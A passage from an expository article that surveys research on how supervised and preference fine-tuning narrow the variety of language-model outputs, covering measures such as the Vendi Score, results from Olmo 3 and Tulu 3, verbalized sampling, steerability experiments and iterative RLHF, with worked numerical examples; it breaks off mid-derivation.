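The Vendi Score converts the pairwise similarities between responses into an effective number of distinct answers. It equals exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of responses. If any two responses are either identical or completely unrelated, the nonzero λs are the shares of responses giving each answer. Sixteen responses split evenly between two answers score 2, while sixteen split fifteen to one score about 1.3.

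All these measures can compare responses to the same prompt or to different prompts. A model that opens every reply with the same compliment varies little across prompts in that respect, even if its replies to any one prompt differ in substance.

### Summaries in 2023

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF on both kinds of variety. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, starting with SFT on human-written summaries. They then fitted a reward model to the roughly 64,000 human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and ran PPO with β = 0.05. They also tested existing models from AlpacaFarm, a project that trained on human preferences about answers to general instructions.

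The researchers drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured variety within prompts by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the results. They measured variety across prompts by taking one response to each prompt and scoring the 500 as a single set.

RLHF substantially reduced variety among responses to the same prompt. It also reduced variety across different prompts, but by less and only on some measures. Skobelev and colleagues point out that these reductions were in the summarisation task, and that the study found no meaningful difference on general instructions. In return, the RLHF models gave better responses than the SFT models according to GPT-4, especially on inputs unlike their training data.

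The RLHF policy started from the SFT model, so the further loss of variety in its summaries happened during RLHF. This is still some of the most direct evidence that training on human ratings can narrow a model's output, although it comes from one task and a very old model.

### Variety through three lines of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the variety of outputs through each stage of a modern training process. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, fiction and contested questions. They drew 16 responses per prompt and removed any written-out reasoning to compare only the final answers.

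The checkpoints belong to three lines that start from the same base model:

- Think reasons before it answers. Its SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards follow.
- Instruct answers directly. It goes through the same stages, but its SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
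- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO, and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

The table shows how semantic variety changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

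Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened before it was trained on any preference pairs. DPO then removed about a tenth of the remaining variety, compared with more than a third in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's variety had already collapsed so far that DPO had little left to remove. The two lines also used somewhat different preference pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the pairs.

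Although Instruct ended SFT 38 points below the base model in variety, this round of SFT made the model more varied. It began with only 38% of the base model's variety and ended with 62%. Broader data may explain the rise, but Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model could have contributed to it.

Training changed the RL-Zero models very little, which makes their 93% less impressive. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time.

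Wording often became more varied while meaning became less varied. On a set of story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Repetition within a single story can also lower the wording score, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that wording differed more from story to story. But anyone who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

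On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of its semantic variety. Its logical variety stayed slightly above 1, so its answers still contradicted each other a little more than they agreed, while Instruct's logical variety fell below 1. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think was expressing different views or just being inconsistent.

The study provides only limited evidence about human ratings because its preference pairs are largely synthetic. Most come from Delta Learning, a method that treats a stronger model's response as preferred to a weaker model's, and Instruct adds pairs judged by GPT models. The results show how DPO behaves after different kinds of SFT, but not how human raters' tastes affect variety.

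### With the reasoning switched off

Think might give similar answers because it reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on six tests of maths, code and following instructions fell by 8 to 32 points. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss comes from the model's weights, not from the reasoning before the answer.

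In the paper's detailed figures, switching off the final Think model's reasoning increased average semantic variety on the three summarisation tasks but not on the other twelve tasks. On the summarisation tasks, the average was 0.11 with reasoning and 0.24 without it, compared with 0.36 for the base model, so switching off reasoning restored about half of what training had removed. On the other twelve, the average was 0.12 either way.

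The extra variety in the summaries may be worth little. On one of the news datasets, the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries fell by 48 points, so many of the new summaries may have been bad. The test also covers only one change to how the model answers, and a different prompt could have a different effect.

### Losing mistakes and losing alternatives

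A base model that gets a maths problem right half the time produces many different wrong answers. Training that removes them reduces variety without removing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety in two ways on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all responses and once across correct responses only.

Suppose variety among all responses falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and variety among correct ones falls from 0.22 to 0.10. The drops are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the loss remains after we set the mistakes aside. The share differed greatly between tasks:

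| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So most of the measured loss of variety came from removing errors in programming, and from giving fewer kinds of correct response in following instructions. These percentages are approximate. The second measure counts a prompt only if the model answers it correctly at least twice, so for a weak model it is weighted towards easier prompts.

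Correct but varied attempts are useful when a developer can draw many and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 points, though Think had only about seven points left to gain. An algebra test allows a fairer comparison, because RL-Zero-Math and Think with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% on it. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero-Math, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 for Think.

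### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether models from different developers also resemble one another. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026).

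In the main analysis, each of 25 models answered each query 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a query was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba produced the identical line "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

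These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would be. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found that even answers from the original responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

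This puts the lower end of the range between models at about the level expected for entirely different ideas. The Vendi Score has the same weakness. If sixteen responses split evenly between two ideas with a similarity of 0.7, the score is about 1.5 rather than 2.

Some of the effect remains in a fairer comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, while Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs from the same model and prompt did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the metaphors about time by their content. A river appeared in 90% of responses from 43 of the original models and in 81% of responses from 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

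Nobody knows how many people would compare time to a river. The metaphor is ancient, so models may simply have learned a human cliché. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

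Neither study shows much about what preference fine-tuning contributes, because both examined finished models. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and training on other models' text as possible reasons for the similarity, but do not establish the cause.

### Reward models and responses that divide people

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each response or pair of responses. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses. The correlations were clearly lower for responses of similar quality and for responses that divided the raters.

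Some of this drop is bound to occur when responses vary less in quality, even if the reward model is just as accurate. Suppose that the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 0.5, that averaging 25 ratings leaves an error of 0.2, and that the reward model makes an independent error of 0.5. The correlation between its scores and the average ratings is then 0.66. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2 and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.26. Selecting responses that divide raters can have a similar effect, because their average ratings are rarely close to the top or bottom of the scale.

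The errors still matter for training, because when β is small, even a small mistaken gap in reward between two equally good responses becomes a large difference in probability. Training can therefore eliminate most of the good responses even if the reward model is accurate enough to distinguish them from bad ones.

### Is preference fine-tuning the cause?

The common explanation for repetitive chatbots is preference fine-tuning. That explanation is complete only if chatbots are less varied than they should be, they lose variety during preference fine-tuning, and the human comparisons or the training objective cause the loss.

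Whether a model's responses are varied enough depends on how varied human responses are. Skobelev and colleagues divide the chance that two of a model's responses match by the chance that two human responses match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, so that two of its answers match 52% of the time. If people split evenly, their answers match 50% of the time, so the ratio is 1.04 and the model is slightly too repetitive. If 90% of people answer A, their answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 0.63 and the model is far too varied.

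One study compared programming solutions from four small instruction-tuned models with human solutions, measuring similarity by the structure of the code. Before further training, the models' ratios to the human level ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with 1 meaning equal to it. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

Their analysis also explains why SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Let p be the human probabilities and b the model's average error on each answer over many training runs. The expected gap between the model's matching rate and the human one is

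variance between runs + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

The variance and the squared errors can only make the model more repetitive. The last term can be positive or negative, and it is negative when the model gives too little probability to the popular answers. In the example where 90% of people answer A, the errors are −0.3 and +0.3. The squared errors add 0.18 and the last term subtracts 0.48, for a total of −0.30, which is the gap between 52% and 82%.

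Models lose variety at different stages of training. The summaries studied by Kirk and colleagues became less varied during RLHF, while Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety during SFT. SFT narrows a model if its examples are narrow, as they are when they come from only two teacher models. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole responses. For example, a model might choose between two first words with equal probability and have only one possible continuation after each. It would have almost no token-level variety, but it could write two completely different stories.

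The stages are also not fully separate, because DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, had itself been trained partly with preference reward models. Some of the narrowness that Think picked up during SFT may therefore come from DeepSeek-R1's preference training. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this, and doing so would require teachers that differ only in whether they had such training.

Preference fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's semantic variety from 0.105 to 0.141. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which doesn't depend on raters' preferences, then cut it to 0.078.

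### The same loss with different pairs

There are good theoretical reasons to expect the training objective to cause some collapse in variety, but the choice of response pairs also matters. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping the DPO loss and changing which responses it compares.

A common way to build DPO pairs is to sample several responses, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues instead form one pool of responses near the top score and another near the bottom. If scores run from 2 to 12 and the margin is 20% of that range, the top pool contains responses that score at least 10, and the bottom pool contains those that score at most 4. The preferred response is the most unusual one in the top pool, and the rejected response is the most ordinary one in the bottom pool. They tried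 several ways to measure how unusual a response is, including its probability under the model and how often its words appear in other responses.

In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, birthplace and job. Before this training, the model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every response in the correct format earned the same reward, so the preferred and rejected pools both contained all the valid responses, and training favoured rare valid answers over common ones. The researchers also included ordinary pairs of valid and invalid responses to protect quality.

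The new method increased the variety of names, places and jobs by up to 30% over the original model and by up to 46% over standard DPO with new pairs generated during training. Standard DPO lost more variety with new pairs than with a fixed set. As the model repeats itself more, the new pairs it learns from also become more repetitive. In a second task, where the model suggested five keywords for a story, the method increased variety by 75% with similar quality.

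DPO doesn't have to make a model repetitive, even at β = 0.1. But the method preserves variety by training the model to prefer unusual answers, a preference no rater expressed. If a developer sets the margin too wide, the model will learn to prefer odd responses to better ones.

### When a narrower range is better

Variety doesn't help users who ask a factual question with one right answer. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety should count only among responses good enough to use. They gave Llama models from different stages of training 108 open-ended programming prompts and drew 32 programs for each prompt. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two valid programs as different if they gave different outputs on the same test inputs.

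Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs overall than SFT and base models, but that their valid programs included more duplicates than those of SFT models. Suppose an SFT model writes 12 valid programs, 11 of them different, and a preference-tuned model writes 28, 18 of them different. The second model repeats itself more but gives a user more programs to choose from.

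The overall gain in programming is less certain than the rise in duplicates, because the published formula also counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and rubbish the other 16 times would score 0.52 out of 1. On 100 creative writing prompts they used another formula, which multiplies the quality of both stories by how different they are:

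quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure too. The score multiplies difference by quality twice, so if quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while difference falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score still rises from 0.20 to 0.32. Whether this weighting is right depends on the user. Someone who wants one story should accept it, but someone who asks for ten plots may prefer the more varied model.

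The fiction results for Olmo 3 show how this can give each reader a better story but leave readers as a group with less variety. The AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Variety is harder to judge on contested questions, because a single answer can contain several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, had a language model label the stance of each response as yes, no, both or other. A model shows distributional pluralism if its answers vary from one attempt to the next as views vary among people, and Overton pluralism if each answer presents the range of reasonable views. Suppose a base model says yes ten times and no six times, and the trained model explains both sides all sixteen times. The trained model's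 stance doesn't vary, but each user reads both views instead of one.

Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake and colleagues as arguing that the loss of variety is just quality control, and respond that this is true for some tasks but not others. Their measures can't establish whether it is true for contested questions, because a drop in semantic variety doesn't show which views were lost. A model that always explains both sides can score as low as one that always takes the same side.

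## Whether the lost range is suppressed or erased

When a fine-tuned model stops giving an answer, training may have only suppressed it, so that a better prompt can still bring it back. The other possibility is that training has erased the answer and no prompt will recover it.

Suppose a user asks whether to plan a holiday in detail or leave it open. Before fine-tuning, a model recommends each about half the time. Afterwards its default has narrowed, and it nearly always recommends a detailed plan. To find out whether fine-tuning suppressed or erased the other answer, we can tell the model to answer as someone who values flexibility. If it still recommends the detailed plan, it has lost steerability on this question. We can also show it both answers and ask which would suit that person. If it picks the detailed plan, it can no longer identify which answer fits the other view.

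A model can have a narrow default without the other two problems. If it switches as soon as the user mentions flexibility, it can serve both kinds of user, provided they say what they want.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, but argue that much of the range survives fine-tuning. Their technique, verbalized sampling, replaces a prompt like "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each.

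They expect this to work because different prompts have different most likely responses. Suppose the base model tells three coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and training makes it always give its most likely response. It then tells the first joke whenever it is asked for one. If it is asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it gives its most likely set instead. If that set contains the three jokes at 50%, 30% and 20%, picking jokes at those rates restores the original mix. The argument assumes that training has not also distorted the set.

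The table shows semantic variety, averaged over a range of commercial and open models, when each model wrote 30 responses to each prompt.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| A list of five | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of asking for one response at a time, but asking for a plain list achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. A model writing a list can see its earlier jokes and avoid repeating them, so some of the extra variety may not come from a distribution that survived training.

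Human raters also found more variety with verbalized sampling. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes averaged 3.01, up from 1.83 with direct prompting. The increase was smaller for poems (1.90 to 2.39) and stories (2.74 to 3.06). Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

The best evidence for suppression comes from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model with public checkpoints. The base model's poems had a variety score of 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% through both stages. After DPO, the model retained 66.8% of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling and 23.8% with direct prompting. DPO halved the variety of direct answers but barely changed the variety under verbalized sampling, as we would expect if it had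 only suppressed the alternatives. The remaining third was already missing after SFT, though it may include poems too incoherent to be worth recovering.

A model's answers can become more varied without matching the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested for a match by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state. Direct prompting kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas. Under verbalized sampling, the probabilities the model gave closely matched (KL divergence 0.12) how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text.

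That match may not extend to other subjects. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probabilities that a described traveller would fly to each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices soon stabilised over repeated requests, but Llama models of different sizes chose the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases. A distribution that a model describes is therefore that model's estimate, and may not match the world or the model's pretraining data.

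### How little the weights change

Another argument for suppression is that fine-tuning seems too slight to erase much. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. Critics, including Lambert, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more than 1,000 examples.

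Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the two sides lacked a shared definition. They measure how hard a task is for a given model by the length of the shortest program that makes the model reach a chosen score. Any prompt, training examples or new weights in the program count towards its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks in maths, translation and following instructions. Pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut this length by several orders of magnitude.

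On this view, suppression and erasure are two ends of a scale. An answer that returns after a one-sentence prompt takes perhaps a hundred bytes to recover, while one that needs hundreds of training examples takes far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured abilities that post-training makes easier to reach, so no one has yet measured how many bytes it takes to recover a view that post-training makes harder to reach.

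A more direct approach is to compare the weights before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) found that DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter version. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models the paper examined. The weights DPO changed were spread across nearly all the layers, so it did more than adjust a final stage that chooses the wording. Repeating DPO with only those weights allowed to change produced almost the same model.

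Sasaki (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, proposes two reasons why the updates are sparse. The preferred and rejected responses in a pair push many weights in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel. The final update also depends mostly on the limited number of pairs that are hardest for the model to separate. Both effects appeared in experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

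Some of the weights that appear unchanged may have changed too little to register. Developers usually store weights in a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, and rounding can hide a small change. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, reports that 77% to 98% of weights never changed in early fine-tuning runs that stored them this way. With more precise storage, almost every weight changed. SFT changed most weights in Mukherjee's comparison despite the same rounding, so DPO's changes are probably smaller than SFT's, but they may not be confined to a few weights.

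Small changes can also do serious damage. Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, equal in size to a real post-training update. The noise barely changed the effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a weight matrix uses, but it cut accuracy on grade-school maths from 60% to 5%. Earlier researchers had taken an unchanged effective rank as a sign that post-training is superficial. Researchers therefore can't infer what a model can still do from the size and shape of an update.

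*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tries to reverse the narrowing by restoring some of the pretrained model's layers in the fine-tuned one. On open-ended questions with many correct answers, this method increased variety in three model families while keeping most answers correct, and it added to the gain from verbalized sampling. Restoring the same number of layers at the very beginning or end of the network worked less well. A developer who has kept the pretrained weights can therefore recover part of the range with little computation. However, the restored layers come from the pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show that the range survived in the fine-tuned one.

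### Training towards one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) provides the main evidence for a deeper loss. The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite poles of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate copy of a model towards each pole of each dimension, twelve runs in total. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

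They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, RLHF to Llama and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and tested checkpoints throughout training. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to answer from each pole, and as recognised only if the model matched the right answer to a description of each pole. The table shows the results for Llama on held-back questions, averaged over the twelve runs. The last column shows the results after further training on recognition questions alone.

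| Share of questions | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The results were almost the same for work and family questions, which were not in the training data, so the model had learned a general leaning and not just answers to particular questions.

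The DPO runs show that a model can develop a narrow default without losing much steerability. GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained pole almost every time at every β tested. With a strong penalty (β = 2), both steerability and recognition stayed above 80%, but at β = 0.05, within the range developers normally use, both fell below 25%.

Under RLHF with unanimous preferences, Llama chose the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and 92% at β = 0.001. These β values don't translate directly to other projects, because the reward models had learned only small score gaps. Many of the RLHF models also put less than 40% of their probability on the two permitted answers, A and B, so some of the measured loss of range may come from general damage to how they answer multiple-choice questions.

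The training data was far more one-sided than ordinary rating data. Each run covered a single dimension, and in SFT every example favoured the same pole. A developer's comparisons mix thousands of topics and considerations, and most comparisons don't concern any given value. The experiment shows that training can destroy steerability, but it doesn't measure how much commercial training destroys. Dierking and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

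Disagreement among raters only partly protected the default. When the researchers reversed the preference on a random 25% of training questions, the reward model still favoured the majority's pole on nearly all questions. At β = 0.001, the policy chose that pole 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous preferences. With 45% reversed, it chose that pole 70% of the time.

### Unable to recognise a view, or in the habit of ignoring it

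Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model that can't identify which answer fits the requested view from one that can but doesn't give it. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, which suggests that the models can't identify the fitting answer.

However, a model could fail the recognition test even if it still represented the difference between the poles. If it chose the trained pole's answer to every question, whatever the instructions, it would be right for one pole and wrong for the other. It would then score zero, because a question counts only if the model is right for both. The training questions had the same two-option form as the test, so they could easily have taught this habit.

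The models also became less able to take a requested view when answering in their own words, a format absent from training, but the loss was much smaller than on multiple-choice questions. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view. When told to take the view that training would oppose, Llama averaged 6.28 before training and 4.89 after 1,314 updates, still slightly on the requested side. By then it was steerable on fewer than 1% of multiple-choice questions.

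The recovery in the table's last column is also easier to explain if training did not erase the distinction. Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a few updates, even though the new training contained no instructions to adopt a view. Steerability in the models' own words rose to 6.63, above its original level. Ten of the twelve models still chose the trained pole by default at least 92% of the time. The recovery was incomplete in other respects. One model's default moved most of the way back, and another gave valid free-form answers only 21% of the time.

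Recognition training may have taught the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced cultural values with the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans on survey questions. Before any training, Llama could match answers to both groups on 13% of questions. After recognition training it could do so on 64%, so most of that ability was new. SFT towards one group had also raised recognition from 13% to 33%, even though steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

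### Setting the mix of views in advance

Recognition training repairs steerability but leaves the narrow default in place. Dierking and colleagues propose a separate method for the default, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target q, which sets how often each view should appear, and adds a penalty with weight γ to the usual objective:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ · KL(p ‖ q)

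Here p is the share of the model's responses that express each view. The researchers prove that the best policy gives view s a share proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+γ)) × q(s)^(γ/(β+γ))

where p_RLHF(s) is its share under ordinary RLHF. In the earlier 60–40 example with an even start, ordinary RLHF gives A 98.3% at β = 0.1. If A and B express opposite views and the target is an even split, adding the new penalty with γ = 0.1 reduces this to 88.4%, and γ = 0.9 reduces it to 60%. If the developer keeps γ at 0.9 and removes the KL penalty to the starting model altogether, B still gets 39%, whereas under ordinary RLHF it would disappear.

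The penalty depends only on the views expressed, so having many possible phrasings doesn't raise a view's probability as it would under MARA. Within each view, the phrasings keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF. A model could therefore express both views in the right proportions but word each one the same way every time.

One language model identifies prompts that concern the chosen dimension, and another rates where each response falls between the two poles. The software compares the target with the ratings pooled over all these prompts, because estimating a separate mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A policy can therefore meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. A user who asks one of these questions repeatedly might never get the other view.

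Dierking and colleagues tried the method in two runs on a Llama model, rewarding one pole of one dimension and setting a target for another dimension. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded pole's average default probability still rose, from 43% to 97% and from 82% to 91%. The method therefore moved the mix of views towards the target without preventing the model from optimising for reward on the other dimension, but the researchers leave open whether it preserves steerability.

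### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model may also describe a range of answers correctly but fail to produce it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

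They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Always answering A when the target is 70–30 gives an error of (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one answer at a time. The comparison favors the descriptions, because the prompt stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it.

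A test on 100 public-opinion questions is more informative, because the prompt didn't contain the answer. The usual way to simulate a survey is to have the model play many different people, each described by age, income, party and so on. With 100 personas per question, the error against real survey results was 0.46. Asking the model directly for the distribution of public opinion gave an error of 0.22. In a subset of these tests, the model gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57% of the persona-question pairs, although real people who fit one description often disagree.

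Preference fine-tuning is only part of the cause. In OLMo 2, whose checkpoints are public, the sampling error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training on verifiable rewards. Mistral 7B also sampled much worse after instruction tuning, although its developer describes using only SFT. Every base model also failed on the two hardest distributions.

Raising the temperature can't easily fix this. On some tasks the top answer's logit was more than 14 above the next one's. Turning that gap into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the GPT-4o interface allows at most 2. Changing the prompt helps more. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona, the survey error fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with no extra calls.

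Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, retrained the model instead. They used GRPO with a reward for each sampled answer x equal to

2 × (target share of x − share of x among the other samples)

If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and 90% of the other samples are A, another A earns −0.4 and a B earns +0.4, so training makes B more common. Before training, a small Qwen model gave heads a 68% probability when told to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. One to three hours of training on a single graphics processor reduced this to 4%, still eight times too high. The model also improved on kinds of distribution it had not trained on, though large errors remained. Base models also sample imperfectly, so such training may teach a new skill as well as undo earlier narrowing.

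### Do the findings conflict?

These studies mostly measure different conditions. The variety scores for verbalized sampling, the sampling errors that Jang and colleagues report, and the Olmo 3 test with reasoning switched off all concern the spread of answers when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. Only Dierking and colleagues measured how training changes steerability and recognition. The weight comparisons don't measure any of these three conditions.

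The results are consistent if training first narrows a model's default responses and, when stronger, also makes the model less steerable. In the DPO runs, GPT-4.1 mini had a narrow default but kept most of its steerability under a strong KL penalty, and it lost most of its default range and steerability under a weak one. Verbalized sampling could then work well on ordinary chatbots, whose training mixes many aims, even if one-sided training can remove a view almost completely.

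Verbalized sampling works only if asking for a distribution avoids the narrowing that affects a request for one answer. This is in some tension with Dierking and colleagues' finding that training on one kind of prompt also changed the answers to differently worded ones, including recognition questions and requests for free-form answers. If that happens in ordinary preference fine-tuning, the described distributions should become narrower too. The variety of Tulu 3's poems stayed stable under verbalized sampling, which is evidence against this, but poems don't express a position the way answers about values do.

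Neither team tried verbalized sampling on a model trained towards one pole, which would be the most useful next test. If the model's five answers included both poles, the opposing view would have been suppressed rather than erased, even if the model ignored direct instructions to adopt it. Five versions of the trained view would suggest a deeper loss but wouldn't prove erasure, because in Dierking and colleagues' experiments a little training on recognition brought back views that the models had almost entirely stopped giving.

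## Repeated rounds of rating, retraining and release

After a round of preference fine-tuning, developers usually gather new comparisons, refit the reward model and train again. Raters compare responses from the SFT model in the first round, and from a policy already shaped by earlier ratings in later rounds.

The developer then chooses whether to train the reward model on the new comparisons alone or on all of them, and whether to start the next policy from the SFT model's weights or the last policy's. The developer also chooses whether the KL penalty measures distance from the original reference policy or from the last policy, which determines whether small preferences add up from round to round.

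### How fresh ratings correct old errors

Suppose the SFT model opens 0.1% of its responses with a quotation. Only about 2 in 1,000 pairs then contain exactly one such response, so the reward model learns almost nothing about quotation openings and might wrongly give them a bonus of 0.7. With that bonus and β = 0.1, the first round raises the share of responses that open with a quotation to 52%.

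In half of all new pairs, one response now has a quotation and the other doesn't. If raters choose the response without the quotation 80% of the time, the refitted reward model gives quotations a penalty of 1.39. A policy trained again from the SFT model then almost never uses them.

This works only if the policy still produces both kinds of response. If the bonus had been 1.4, the first round would have raised the share of quotations to 99.9%, and again only about 2 in 1,000 pairs would contain one response of each kind. Fresh ratings also can't remove a habit that raters like, such as using lists.

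### Why small tilts multiply

With the SFT model π₀ as the reference, the best policy in the first round is

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

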